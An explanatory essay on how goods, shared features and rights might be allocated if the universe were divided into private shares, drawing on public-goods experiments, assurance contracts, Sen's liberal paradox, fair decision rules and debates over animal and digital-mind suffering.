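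Many people cooperate anyway. In a typical experiment described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ten students receive €10 each and put as much as they like into a common fund. The experimenter doubles the fund and divides it equally among them. If everyone gave everything, each student would end with €20, but a student who gave nothing while the others gave everything would end with €28. Total contributions usually reach 40 to 60 per cent of the best possible amount. They fall when the game is repeated, partly because some people give only as long as others do, but they don't fall to zero.

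A student who gives a euro in this game gets 20 cents back, while an owner in Forethought's model who gives a dollar gets back the equivalent of one fifty-millionth of a cent. Forethought also doubts that social pressure works well in groups larger than hundreds or thousands of people. Friedman made much the same point when he contrasted small communities with large, impersonal ones.

### Voluntary contracts

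Sellers can fund some public goods by tying them to something private. British ports, for example, charged ships fees that financed lighthouses. This does not work for a moral public good, because no one can stop a person from being glad that it exists. Owners could instead sign an assurance contract, under which they pay only if enough others sign.

A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs gives each person a strong reason to sign, but a single refusal defeats it. Requiring only 90 per cent to sign avoids this, but then people may hope that enough others will sign without them. Forethought models 1,000 people who each value a dollar of the shared good at one cent. If at least 900 sign, each signatory pays $1. One person's signature decides the outcome only if exactly 899 others sign, in which case that person pays $1 and receives $9 of value. If 900 or more others sign, the extra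 dollar is wasted. In equilibrium, each person signs with a probability of about 89.5 per cent, and the contract succeeds about a third of the time.

Larger gains do not guarantee success. Suppose 100 million people value the shared good at a thousandth of a per cent of private spending. Each would gain $900 for $1, but by Forethought's formula the contract would succeed only about 0.1 per cent of the time. (The 0.001 per cent printed in the text is probably a mistake, since 0.001 is the probability as a fraction.) In Forethought's main example, each of the 10 billion people would gain only $1.80 for $1 and would have an 80 per cent chance of signing, so the chance that 90 per cent sign is practically zero.

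These figures assume that everyone signs with the same probability. In another equilibrium, exactly 900 of the 1,000 people sign, each knowing that the contract would fail without them. A lottery could choose the 900, but then a single refusal among them would make the contract fail, just as when everyone must sign.

Forethought finds similar problems with other contracts. Promising to pay signers if a contract fails gives people a little more reason to sign, but they can still hope that others will fund the good without them. Quadratic funding attracts donors by matching their gifts, so someone has to provide the matching money. Forethought also cites a proof by Saijo and Yamato (2010) that certain one-off voluntary schemes cannot guarantee that everyone takes part. Forethought has looked less at schemes with several rounds, in which people can see who has already paid.

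Advanced technology might make contracts more reliable but also create a new way to free-ride. Suppose an organiser can predict perfectly who would accept a deal, and offers it only to those people. Someone could then alter their own mind to stop caring about the shared good. The organiser would leave them out, the others would pay, and the person would still get what they had originally wanted. If everyone did this, the good would get no funding.

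The organiser could deter people from giving up their concern for the good by promising in advance to include everyone who had ever cared about it. Someone who stopped caring would then refuse to pay and wreck the deal, which would be bad by their original values. But the organiser would need a reliable record of people's past values and would have to make the promise before anyone changed theirs. Forethought suspects that this race to act first may have no solution.

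### Cooperation with distant agents

Forethought's most speculative proposal is evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL. It relies on evidential decision theory, under which people should judge an act by what it would indicate about the world as well as by what it would cause. A large enough universe may contain enormous numbers of agents who reason much like a given person. If that person funds a shared good, this is evidence that the others do too, even though they are too far away for that person to influence.

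Distant agents' private projects are worth something to this person only if the agents share the person's private aims, as an exact copy might. But the person values the shared good wherever it is. ECL therefore multiplies the value of spending on the shared good by

(number of similar agents who share the person's common values) ÷ (number who share the person's private values).

Forethought thinks this multiplier could exceed 10³⁰. In its main example, a multiplier above 5 billion would make the shared good the better purchase. Even a ruler who owned the whole Earth would have a reason to give. Free-riding would also lose its appeal, because people who kept their money would have evidence that everyone similar to them was doing the same.

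Causal decision theorists reject this reasoning. They hold that people should choose by what their acts cause, and distant agents will act the same way whatever anyone here decides, so a dollar given still adds only one dollar to the shared good. Philosophers have not settled which theory is right. People who accept the evidential theory may still disagree about the multiplier, as Forethought's authors do. The multiplier could be small if agents who reason alike usually have the same private aims too. Weak correlations also raise the number of agents needed. If the others' choices correlate with a person's own only 1 per cent as strongly as an exact copy's would, the ratio of agents has to exceed 500 billion instead of 5 billion.

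Evidential reasoning could not easily replace a tax even among the 10 billion owners. A dollar from each of them is worth 0.05 to every owner, while a dollar spent on private projects is worth 0.025 to the owner who spends it. To prefer giving, an owner would therefore have to expect that their own dollar goes along with at least 50 cents more from each of the others. People's willingness to give varies too much for that to be likely, so ECL's case for giving depends mainly on agents whom nobody on Earth can observe.

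## Shared features of the world that cannot be divided

Taxes, norms and contracts are ways to provide something that nearly everyone wants, but they do not settle what a shared feature should be like when people want different things.

### One variable in everyone's satisfaction

Let *z* be a shared feature, such as whether the Sun continues to exist. Person *i*'s satisfaction is uᵢ(xᵢ, z). This is the same form as with Hammond's public environment, except that *z* is a single choice rather than the sum of individual contributions.

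Suppose Ana gains 2 if the Sun stays, Ben gains 2 if someone dismantles it for materials, and neither cares what the other holds. They trade as before, and each gets 3 from their bundle. If the Sun stays, Ana ends with 5 and Ben with 3, and if it goes, the reverse. Both outcomes are efficient, and the bundles and prices are the same in both, so the division doesn't determine which one occurs. Making Ana or Ben the Sun's owner would settle the matter only by letting one of them decide for both.

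*On Eating the Sun*, an online essay, argues that someone will eventually face this choice. The Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, and an advanced civilisation could turn that mass into computers. The essay predicts that machines will take up at least half of the Sun within 10,000 years. One commenter thinks it will take longer, because pulling the Sun apart requires as much energy as it puts out in something on the order of 20 million years, although heat already inside it would supply about half of that energy.

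*Splitting the Sun Equally* proposes giving everyone a tradable share of the Sun's output, but dividing the output doesn't settle whether to keep the Sun. Leaving it alone is also a contested choice. One commenter on *On Eating the Sun* argues that letting the Sun burn is the irreversible option, because the fuel is gone for good. Another replies that environmentalism means letting things work as they naturally did.

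The permitted risk of a disaster that would destroy every share is also a shared feature. If nine billion people agreed to cap the total risk at 1 per cent, each could receive a permit for about one part in a trillion and trade it like any other good. Trading permits would not determine whether 1 per cent was the right cap, and even selfish people may disagree about that. Suppose *z* is the probability of disaster, and dangerous experiments make the shares more valuable if they survive. If one person's expected satisfaction is (1 − z)(1 + 2z), their preferred risk is 25 per cent. Someone who benefits half as much from the experiments has an expected satisfaction of (1 − z)(1 + z) and prefers no risk.

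### Somewhere and nowhere

Some preferences about the whole world do not lead to such a conflict. Suppose one person wants a certain kind of forest to exist somewhere, and another wants it to exist nowhere. The first can plant the forest in their own share, whatever everyone else does, while the second needs every owner not to plant it. If there are 1,000 owners and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of planting the forest, the chance that it exists somewhere is about 99.996 per cent, and the chance that it exists nowhere is about 0.004 per cent.

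A wish that something be true everywhere, like the believer's wish for universal worship or the wish that no suffering exist anywhere, is just as demanding. Other preferences fall in between. Someone who wants a tenth of all galaxies to stay wild needs many owners to cooperate, but not all of them.

A "somewhere" preference is harder to satisfy when only one place will do. Anyone who wants to live under a yellow star could have one in their own share, but there is only one Sun. A participant in the discussion of *On Eating the Sun* suggests lighting the Earth artificially, with less than a billionth of the Sun's output, so that life on the surface would look and feel nearly the same. This would satisfy people who value sunshine, but not those who value the Sun itself. Another would remove two thirds of the Sun's mass, so that it could last for trillions of years, and use mirrors or changed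 orbits to give the Earth more light. Both sides might be fairly content with such a compromise, so it is worth looking for intermediate values of *z* before treating the choice as all or nothing.

### Values that do not add up across shares

Some people judge the world by a quantity that is not a sum of what each share contributes. Suppose Ana cares about the average well-being of everyone who exists. She can leave her share empty or settle 100 people there, each with a well-being of 5. The resulting average depends on who lives in Ben's share, as the table shows.

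| Ben's share | Average if Ana's share is empty | Average if Ana settles 100 people at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people at 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 100 people at 9 | 9 | 7 |

Ana should settle her share in the first case and leave it empty in the second. If she cared about total rather than average well-being, settling it would add 500 in both cases and she could ignore Ben. With billions of shares, one owner hardly changes the average, but whether a new settlement raises or lowers it still depends on everybody else, and an owner in a distant galaxy might never find out which it does.

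Variety raises a similar problem. If every owner builds the best civilisation they can imagine, they may all build the same one, though many of them would have preferred a varied universe. Some people also care about how well-being changes over the course of history. They might prefer three centuries in which well-being goes from 1 to 2 to 3 over three in which it goes from 3 to 2 to 1, though the totals are equal. If a settlement released space in stages, people with this preference could not decide how to use a late share without knowing what had happened in the earlier ones.

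Preferences like Ana's are not separable, so people who hold them would not simply trade as if they were selfish. They would need to coordinate their plans, and prices alone may not give them enough information to do so.

### Valuing what one never uses

John Krutilla, an economist at Resources for the Future, argued in *Conservation Reconsidered* (1967) that people care about more than the places they visit or use, which would make shared features matter more. According to Resources' *"Conservation Reconsidered" Turns 50*, most economists remember the article for listing different reasons to value nature: people use it, they may want the option of enjoying it later, and they may simply be glad that a unique landscape exists. Economists call the last of these existence value. CEnREP (2017), an environmental economics centre at North Carolina State University, quotes him as saying that preserving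 such places is "a significant part of the real income of many individuals". In another article that year, Krutilla noted that many changes to the American landscape were irreversible.

People's purchases provide little evidence of existence value. *Contingent Valuation*, a review of the disputes over measuring it, warns that estimates based on market behaviour can miss gains and losses for this reason. Researchers therefore use contingent valuation surveys, in which they describe a hypothetical programme and ask people what they would pay for it.

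The best-known survey of this kind followed the wreck of the tanker Exxon Valdez, which spilled oil off Alaska in March 1989. *A Contingent Valuation Study of Lost Passive Use Values* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 1992), written for the state of Alaska, estimated that Americans would pay about $3 billion in total, or roughly $30 per household, to prevent a similar spill. The survey sampled households nationally, not just people who lived near the spill (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*, 2003). Hausman, Leonard and McFadden (1995) put the direct loss from missed recreation at about $4 million. If both figures are even roughly right, almost all the damage was to people who had no plans to visit the area.

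The main objection to surveys of what people would pay is that the answers barely respond to scale. Desvousges and colleagues (2010), in *Measuring nonuse damages using contingent valuation*, tested this by asking separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. People who valued each bird would surely offer more to save a hundred times as many, so critics suspect that such answers express support for a good cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Natural Resources* reports the related worry that including nonuse values makes damage assessments arbitrary.

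A flat response can be rational. Someone who thinks that oil ponds should kill no birds anywhere might pay the same to end the practice, however many birds it kills. But a survey cannot easily distinguish this person from someone who ignored the number. The evidence that people care about things they never use seems strong, but the dollar figures are too unreliable to use in deciding how much of a shared feature to preserve.

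### Dividing decisions instead of resources

When people have to settle several shared features, they can compromise by letting different people get their way on different ones. *Fair Public Decision Making* (Conitzer, Freeman and Shah, 2016) illustrates this with Alice, who likes Italian food, and Bob, who prefers Indian. If they are only choosing a restaurant, one of them will be disappointed, but Bob may accept an Italian restaurant if he gets to choose the film afterwards.

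Envy-freeness doesn't help here, because if Alice and Bob changed places, they would still be eating the same food at the same table. Conitzer and colleagues therefore use proportionality, which for decisions means that each person gets at least 1/*n* of the value they would get by making every decision alone. They too assume additive values.

Suppose three people face nine yes-or-no issues. Two of them always agree, the third always disagrees with them, and each person gains 1 from every issue that goes their way. A person who decided every issue alone would gain 9, so each person's proportional share is a third of that, or 3. Majority rule gives the two who agree 9 each and the third person nothing. Proportionality requires that the third person win at least three issues.

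| Method | Issues the pair wins | Issues the third person wins | Product of the three satisfactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Taking turns to decide an issue | 6 | 3 | 108 |
| Making the product as large as possible | 6 | 3 | 108 |
| Helping the worst-off first | 5 | 4 | 100 |

All four outcomes are efficient, because changing any decision would hurt someone. Efficiency therefore gives no reason to prefer majority rule to the others.

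Taking turns can be wasteful when an issue has a compromise option. Suppose Ana and Ben face two issues. On both issues, each person's favourite option gives them 1 and the other person 0, while a compromise gives both two thirds. If Ana decides one issue and Ben the other, each gets a total of 1. If they compromise on both, each gets four thirds. Maximum Nash welfare, which chooses the outcome with the highest product of their total utilities, avoids this waste because that outcome is always efficient.

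Nash welfare does not always give everyone their proportional share, but Conitzer and colleagues prove that it comes close. Any one person would reach their share if a single issue were switched to their favourite option. This guarantee is very weak in a large population. If there are no more issues than people, every outcome meets it, because winning one's most important issue is worth at least 1/*n* of winning them all, where *n* is the number of people. With nine billion people, the guarantee could rule out an outcome only if there were more than nine billion issues. The method can do much better than its guarantee. If six billion people in the example were on one side and three billion on the other, the smaller group would still win three of the nine issues.

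When decisions cause losses, switching one issue may not be enough to give everyone their proportional share. Suppose Ana and Ben disagree on three issues, and each loses 100 whenever a decision goes against them. One of them must lose at least twice, for a total of −200 or worse. Either would lose nothing by deciding all three issues, so each has a proportional share of 0, but switching one issue would still leave the loser at −100 at best. Aziz and colleagues instead use a general fair share, which adds half the gap between a person's worst and best outcomes to the worst. Here the worst is −300 and the best is 0, so the share is −150, and someone who loses twice can reach it by switching one issue. They prove that people can always get within one issue of this standard by taking turns to decide the issue where the gap between their own best and worst options is largest.

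People may also gain by hiding their preferences, which *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions* (2023) calls free-riding. Suppose all three people agree on one of the nine issues and split as before on the other eight. Maximising the product gives the third person two of those eight. If that person pretends not to care about the agreed issue, they get three of the eight and still get their way on the agreed one.

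All these methods need issues that people can decide separately. *Proportionality for Constrained Public Decisions* (2024) studies cases in which some combinations of decisions are impossible. Such constraints can rule out compromise. For example, if dismantling the Sun would also destroy a dozen places that people want to keep, the losing side cannot be compensated by sparing those places.

### When there is only one issue

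With a single yes-or-no issue and a two-to-one split, no outcome gives everyone a proportional share, but a lottery can do so in expectation. If the majority's option has probability *p*, the product of expected satisfactions is p²(1 − p), which is highest when *p* is two thirds, giving the minority a one-third chance of winning.

A lottery gives each side a fair chance, but the result may still be unfair, because one side gets everything it wanted and the other gets nothing. If the choice is irreversible, no later draw can even things out. A lottery among nine billion people's favourite options would also give some chance to an option that only one person wants, even if that person wants to destroy everything. A lottery may also be worse for everybody than a compromise. If removing part of the Sun gave each person 0.7 of what they would get from winning outright, both sides would prefer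 that to a lottery with expected values of two thirds and one third.

Winners can use private resources to compensate losers, but they may have to give up a lot. If the Sun goes, Ben could give Ana all of good 2, but his satisfaction would fall from 5 to 2, while hers would rise only from 3 to 4, still short of the 5 she would have had with the Sun.

In a very rich world, compensation might be cheaper. A participant in the discussion of *On Eating the Sun* roughly estimates that waiting two years to dismantle the Sun would put 0.00000004 per cent of the universe out of reach. If nine billion people owned equal shares, this would equal 3.6 shares, so 36 people could make up the loss by each giving up a tenth of their share. Another participant doubts that the delay would put much out of reach at all, since industry could grow by using other stars or a thousandth of the Sun's mass.

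However, someone must first decide who compensates whom. If people who love the Sun have to buy its survival, they can pay no more than they own. If everyone else has to buy their consent, a single person could refuse any sum. An offer of money for a sacred place would insult some people. People would also have a reason to misreport how much they care, as they do with Lindahl's personal prices.

A vote needs no payments and is harder to manipulate when there are only two options. But the minority gets nothing, even if it cares far more than the majority. In the same discussion, one commenter is confident that no majority would agree to dismantle the Sun within a few years. Another replies that majorities also dislike dense housing, and that uninformed opposition should not block projects that do more good than harm. This reply has some force when people are mistaken about a project's effects,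 but people can be attached to the Sun without being mistaken about anything.

Repeated votes on an irreversible change also favour the side that wants it. If each generation votes on whether to dismantle the Sun, those who want to keep it must win every time, because a single loss is permanent. If they have a 1 per cent chance of losing each vote, the Sun has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving a hundred votes. Requiring a large majority for any change would improve its chances, but would also let a minority keep the Sun against the wishes of most people.

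## Nosy preferences and Sen's liberal paradox

People have to decide together whether to keep the Sun, because there is only one. Each owner can decide alone what to do in private, but when people have nosy preferences, this can lead to a world that all of them like less than another they could have had. The economist Amartya Sen proved a general version of this in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970).

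### Sen's theorem

Sen considered rules that take everyone's rankings of the possible states of the world and produce a single ranking for society. He imposed three conditions:

- Unrestricted preferences: the rule must work whatever rankings people have.
- The Pareto principle: if everyone prefers one state to another, society must rank it higher.
- Minimal liberalism: at least two people must each be decisive over at least one pair of states, so that society ranks that pair as they do, whatever anyone else thinks. The two states should differ only in a personal matter, such as whether someone sleeps on their back or their side.

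According to the theorem, every rule that meets these conditions will sometimes rank states in a circle, so that none of them is best. Sen illustrated this with a prude, a lewd reader and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude finds the book disgusting, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd reader enjoy it. The lewd reader would enjoy the book, but would enjoy the prude's discomfort at reading it even more.

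| | Prude | Lewd reader |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it |
| Middle | The prude reads it | The lewd reader reads it |
| Worst | The lewd reader reads it | Nobody reads it |

1. Whether the lewd reader reads the book is his own business. He would rather read it than have nobody read it, so society must agree.
2. Whether the prude reads the book is the prude's business. He would rather nobody read it than read it himself, so society must agree with that too.
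3. Both would rather the prude read the book than the lewd reader, so by the Pareto principle society must rank the prude's reading it above the lewd reader's.

Whatever happens to the book, society therefore ranks something else higher.

The same thing can happen when the two personal matters are unrelated. Suppose Ana is decisive between *x* and *y*, and Ben between *z* and *w*. Ana ranks the four states *w*, *x*, *y*, *z* from best to worst, and Ben ranks them *y*, *z*, *w*, *x*. Society must put *x* above *y* because of Ana, *y* above *z* because both agree, *z* above *w* because of Ben, and *w* above *x* because both agree. If Ana and Ben are decisive over the same pair, disagreeing about that pair is enough to cause the problem.

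According to the science website Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has proved that the conflict can arise even when we allow for the different ways people understand the same events. Some people had hoped that allowing for these differences would avoid the conflict.

### Two owners who would both prefer another world

Private shares make each owner decisive in Sen's sense. If two worlds differ only in what happens in Ana's share, Ana decides between them. Suppose Ana and Ben disapprove of each other's way of life. Each gains 1 from using their own share as they like and loses 2 if the other does the same. The table gives Ana's satisfaction first.

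| | Ben does as he likes | Ben gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Ana does as she likes | −1, −1 | 1, −2 |
| Ana gives way | −2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Ana and Ben each gain 1 by doing as they like, whatever the other does. Free choice therefore leaves both at −1, although both would be at 0 if both gave way. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

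The earlier results on efficiency concerned markets, but Sen's theorem shows that replacing markets with another institution would not avoid the problem. With preferences like these, no rule can both leave each owner in full control and respect everything that the owners agree on.

With two owners, the conflict arises only if each minds the other's conduct more than they value their own freedom. Much weaker objections are enough when there are many owners. Suppose nine billion people each gain 1 from doing as they like and lose a tiny amount for every other person who does the same. If that amount is more than about one nine-billionth, they would all be better off if everyone held back. Mutual restraint is then a public good, and each person is tempted to free-ride on the restraint of others.

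Sen's version of the Pareto principle applies only when everybody prefers a change, which will rarely happen with billions of people. But Chang also describes a stronger version, which requires only that somebody prefer the change and nobody oppose it. Under that version, Ana and Ben are enough to create the conflict if everyone else is indifferent.

### Control that conflicts with itself

Minimal liberalism gives each person control over one pair of states, whereas an owner controls everything in their share. Suzumura's *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures* (2007) credits Farrell and Gibbard with showing that rights this broad can conflict even without the Pareto principle.

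Suppose Ana wants her house to be the same colour as Ben's, and Ben wants his to be different from hers. If both houses are white, Ben prefers to paint his blue. Ana then prefers to paint hers blue too. Ben then prefers to paint his white again, and once he has, Ana prefers to paint hers white too. Each step changes only the painter's own house, so a society that respects each owner's control over its colour must rank these four worlds in a circle.

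The philosopher Allan Gibbard suggested giving people a say over many matters, but only where their preference is unconditional. Ana could insist on a white house if she wanted one whatever colour Ben chose for his, but not if she only wanted to match him. People with separable preferences always meet this condition, but someone who cares about everyone's average well-being may not.

Unconditional preferences prevent the circle of colours but not Sen's circle. In the example where Ana and Ben disapprove of each other's way of life, each prefers to do as they like whatever the other does, and they still end up at −1.

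### Rights that people can waive

For Sen's case, Gibbard proposed making rights alienable, so that people can give them up when insisting on them would do them no good. Suppose the prude insists on his right not to read the book. The lewd reader can then use his own right to read it, which is the outcome the prude likes least. The prude therefore does better to waive his right and read the book, which is the lewd reader's favourite outcome. The waiver removes the circle, and the Pareto principle holds.

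Karni's *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics* examined how Gibbard's system works, and Chang cites it for showing that people who cheat can manipulate the system. The book example suggests how this could happen. Suppose the lewd reader has no wish to read the book and only wants to see the prude suffer. If he admits this, nobody reads it, but if he pretends to be eager to read it, the prude waives his right and reads it himself. In a divided universe, an owner could likewise threaten to do something repulsive at home to extract concessions from the neighbours.

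Sen objected that in Gibbard's system the Pareto principle always overrides rights when the two conflict, so people's wishes about each other's lives override their wishes about their own. Chang replies that this happens only when someone cares more about the other person's life than about their own, and that a liberal should respect this priority. Chang's reply seems right about the prude if he knows what the lewd reader really wants, but it is less convincing when the prude gives in to a threat.

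Suzumura describes another restriction on rights that is compatible with the Pareto principle. This restriction limits the use of rights according to the philosopher John Rawls's idea of giving priority to the worst off. Applying it requires comparing how well off different people are, which the envy test and the Pareto principle were designed to avoid.

### Discounting meddlesome preferences

In 1975, Julian Blau looked for the source of Sen's conflict in people's preferences. He called people meddlesome if they feel more strongly about someone else's private matter than about their own, and proved that with two people, the conflict arises only if both are meddlesome.

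A ranking doesn't usually show how strong a preference is, but here it can. Ana ranks the four states in the order *w*, *x*, *y*, *z*. She is supposed to decide between *x* and *y*, and Ben between *w* and *z*. Since *x* and *y* both lie between *w* and *z* in her ranking, the gap in her satisfaction between *w* and *z* must be larger than the gap between *x* and *y*, however it is measured. Ben, however, prefers *z* to *w*. If society refused to count preferences like Ana's against him, it could respect both people's rights without contradiction.

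Sen proposed a gentler version in 1976, which Suzumura reconstructs. A person counts as liberal if they ask society to consider only the part of their ranking compatible with everyone's choices about their own affairs. In the book case, those choices rank the outcomes from best to worst as follows: the lewd reader reads it, nobody reads it, the prude reads it. A liberal prude still wants society to count his preference for not reading the book himself, but not his preference for reading it over letting the lewd reader have it. The Pareto principle then doesn't apply to that pair, and the lewd reader gets the book.

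A single liberal is enough to avoid the paradox, however many people there are, because the Pareto principle applies only when everyone agrees. This works only if the rights do not already conflict with each other, as they do over the colours of the houses.

The drawback is that the prude still dislikes the result. If he had really stopped minding what the lewd reader reads, there would have been no conflict to resolve. He and the lewd reader would both prefer that the prude read the book instead. Discounting the prude's preference may be reasonable if he asks for it, but imposing that discount is harder to justify when both people want to switch outcomes. Whether society should ignore some preferences because they are immoral is a separate question.

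Two other critics, Hillinger and Lapham, thought that the right to choose had to be given up. They argued that liberalism contains no general presumption in favour of free choice when one person's choices affect another's welfare. Sen (1971), in a reply with the same title as his original paper, called this kind of liberalism an "empty box" because it would protect people's choices only when nobody objected, and so would not protect privacy or minorities. The reply applies even more strongly to private shares, because among billions of people somebody is likely to object to almost anything an owner does.

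### Rights as limits on the options

Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that Sen had misunderstood what rights do. In Nozick's view, a right lets its holder settle some facts about the world, rather than determining how society ranks two states. Society then chooses among the remaining possibilities. The prude decides not to read the book and the lewd reader decides to read it, which leaves society nothing to rank, so no circle arises.

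Suzumura lists several economists and philosophers who developed this idea, including Gärdenfors and Sugden. They use game theory to describe rights by what each person is free to do. This description also fits ordinary ownership better. Ana has a right to paint her house if she is allowed to paint it, whether or not she cares about the colour of Ben's. Ana and Ben may keep repainting, but their rights don't contradict each other.

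Under Nozick's account, Ana and Ben still end up at −1 when both could be at 0. Nozick would not see this loss as an objection, because he gives rights priority over the Pareto principle. But private shares appeal partly because they promise efficiency as well as freedom, and people who choose them for that reason have to care about the loss. If owners may settle everything that happens inside their shares, society decides only about shared features such as the Sun.

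### A contract about the book

Perhaps the two should make a deal in which the prude promises to read the book and the lewd reader promises not to. The philosopher Russell Hardin, whom Chang quotes, called Sen "transparently wrong" to regard the result as illiberal, since the right to make contracts is among the most important liberal rights. Holbo (2009) agrees in *Lewd and Prude*, arguing that liberalism permits people to make foolish agreements and that this pair's agreement is foolish but efficient.

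Sen doubted that the two would make the trade. One of them might be a committed libertarian who thinks people should mind their own business and therefore "sees no moral gain" in it. Chang answers that this person then prefers, all things considered, to let the lewd reader have the book, so the two no longer both prefer the trade and the Pareto principle does not require it. Sen distinguished what people choose from what makes them happy, and held that both might be happier after a trade that one of them refuses on principle. But if the person refusing knows this, it is hard to see why society should want them to trade.

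G. A. Cohen's version of the story, which Holbo quotes, gives another reason for doubt. The lewd reader wants the prude to read the book because he expects it to corrupt the prude, while the prude thinks it less dangerous to read the book himself than to let the lewd reader read it. If the lewd reader is right, the prude may regret the deal. If the lewd reader is wrong, he has given up the book for nothing. Both agree beforehand only because they expect different outcomes.

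Sen also answered that the contract would be hard to enforce. Once the prude has the book, he can leave it unread, which is what he wanted all along. Chang treats this as a practical problem that doesn't affect whether the trade would be good. This is a fair reply to Sen's ethical claim, but a scheme for dividing the universe also has to work in practice.

A commenter on Holbo's essay thinks enforcement also raises a moral problem. If the lewd reader picked up another copy a week later, the state would have to fine him, and then imprison him if he refused to pay. Another commenter replies that no liberal state would enforce such a contract, and that the two could only have an agreement between friends. Holbo would let the state enforce some foolish contracts, but not extreme ones such as selling oneself into slavery. Deals about private conduct are an awkward case because checking that people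 keep them means watching what they do at home.

The economist Pedro Schwartz, writing for Econlib, argues that ownership of the book avoids the difficulty. If the lewd reader owns the only copy, the prude can buy it from him and lock it away, and both gain if the price is high enough. Nobody then has to check what anyone reads. But this works only because there is one copy. The owner of a galaxy can make as many books as they like, so anyone who objects would have to buy the whole galaxy or a promise about what happens in it.

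### Patchwork cosmopolitanism

*In the Name of All That Needs Saving* proposes a "patchwork" cosmopolitanism that gives nosy preferences some weight without letting them override an owner. People with similar aims shape a region together, and its size depends on their stake. In the essay's example, two flatmates want red walls and one wants blue. Painting everything purple would please nobody, so the one who wants blue should get a blue third. People's wishes about the whole universe also take effect, weakly, wherever a region's owners are indifferent, but never where they are opposed.

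This improves on ordinary ownership in some cases. If Ana wants there to be more yellow stars and a distant owner doesn't care, the owner normally has no reason to do anything about it. Under the patchwork rule, Ana gets some of what she wants and nobody loses.

The rule doesn't help the prude. He wants the lewd reader not to read the book, and the lewd reader wants him to read it, but each opposes the other's wish, so neither wish takes effect. The lewd reader therefore reads the book, although both would rather the prude did. The rule keeps each person's control over their own reading but gives up the Pareto principle. The essay leaves open whether the two could agree to waive their objections, but it explicitly allows people to pass on the resources they receive, so an exchange of promises would be in its spirit.

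Cruelty is a more serious test. Suppose an owner keeps animals in cramped conditions for convenience and is indifferent to their suffering. If better conditions would take nothing from the owner, the owner has no preference, and other people's wish to end the suffering decides the matter. But if better conditions would take even a thousandth of what the owner produces, the owner has a reason to oppose them. On a strict reading, the rule then protects the cruelty, however much everyone else cares.

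On a looser reading, the owner is indifferent to the suffering, so others may decide about it even at the owner's expense. But the same owner may also be indifferent to religion, and others could then make the owner pay for temples. The essay sets no limit on how much owners can be made to give up for things they are indifferent to. Under either reading, an owner who enjoys cruelty has a stronger claim to be left alone than one who doesn't care.

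The essay's proposal protects the animals in another way. It would give every being whose interests matter control over resources, and would not let conscious beings suffer in places cut off from outside view if this can be avoided. The animals' own opposition then counts, so the owner does not have sole control of the region. This protects them better than the sympathy of strangers would, but it requires agreement about which beings count and how much.

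The essay gives an example of a world with two people, Alice and Bob, and two chickens. Alice gives a human ten times the weight of a chicken, so each chicken would receive 1/22 of the resources. Bob gives them equal weight, so each would receive a quarter. The essay combines the two views by balancing them so that Alice's view assigns as much to Bob as Bob's assigns to Alice, which leaves each chicken with about 18 per cent. This works only because the chickens have no say at that stage. If they did, the same procedure would leave them controlling everything, because they care only about chickens and would give nothing to Alice or Bob. Alice and Bob disagree about what happens in other shares, and the patchwork rule can't settle that disagreement, because the owners have to be identified before anyone can check whether they object.

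### How people treat other people's choices

Experiments show that many people want to limit what others may choose. In *What Motivates Paternalism?*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021) had some participants decide which payments others could choose from, including smaller payments that came sooner. These participants often removed the smaller, earlier payments, even when they could have given advice instead, and believed that they were helping. They acted more as if they were holding others to their own ideals than as if they were removing temptations they wished they could resist themselves.

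Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2019), in *Paying for Kidneys?*, asked a representative sample of Americans whether the law should allow payments to kidney donors, a practice many people find immoral. They varied the payment system and the number of extra transplants it would produce. Many respondents supported or opposed payment regardless of the number, but about 20 per cent would switch to supporting it if it led to enough extra transplants. Respondents especially disliked direct payment by patients, which they considered unfair. The researchers also let people donate real money to a foundation that supports paying donors, and the results were consistent with the survey answers.

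Not all of this opposition is strictly nosy, since some people may fear that poor patients would lose out. The experiments also don't show that people would, like the prude, give up control of their own lives to gain control over others'. The conflict in the kidney study is also of a more common kind than Sen's. The prude and the lewd reader agree on an outcome that their rights prevent, whereas supporters and opponents of payment want opposite laws, so the Pareto principle can't determine which side should win.

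## Moral objections to suffering in someone else's share

People who disagree about paying kidney donors can speak for themselves. But if an owner keeps animals or digital minds (computer programs that can feel) in misery, the victims usually have no vote and no share. Other owners may object on their behalf, though how strongly they object depends on how much they care, which may have little to do with how much the victims suffer.

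### The victim and the objector

Suppose Ben's farm causes his animals a total of *s* in suffering and makes Ana, who objects to it, worse off by *k*. If Ana stopped caring, *k* would fall to zero and the animals would suffer just as much. If Ben paid her enough to make up for *k*, both owners would be content, and the outcome would pass an efficiency test that covered only the two of them. Ana can also lose *k* when *s* is zero, for example if she wrongly believes that Ben's computers are conscious.

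Ana's objection is a preference, and a settlement has to specify how much weight it gets. But the animals have a claim whether or not any owner objects. In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret defends such claims against a proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Under Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", a superintelligent AI would do what humans would agree they wanted if they knew more and had longer to think. Its defenders say that if animals matter, humans would come to see this, and the AI would then protect them.

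Moret asks what people would think of an AI that followed only the considered wishes of the chief executive whose company built it, or only those of men. The executive might care about everyone, but nobody else would want to depend on that. If an AI followed only human wishes, animals and digital minds would depend on humans in the same way, and Moret thinks their position would be worse. People tend to care less about beings unlike themselves, and they already accept the suffering on factory farms for slightly tastier food. Factory farming is imperfect evidence of what people would want after long reflection, but the argument holds as long as there is a real chance that they would still care too little.

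He also argues that the victims of very large-scale suffering would probably not be human. Digital minds would be easy to copy. Wild animals go on breeding and suffering without anyone's help, whereas humans would resist, escape or stop having children. And an owner may not know whether a program or an insect suffers, and so could cause enormous suffering through neglect.

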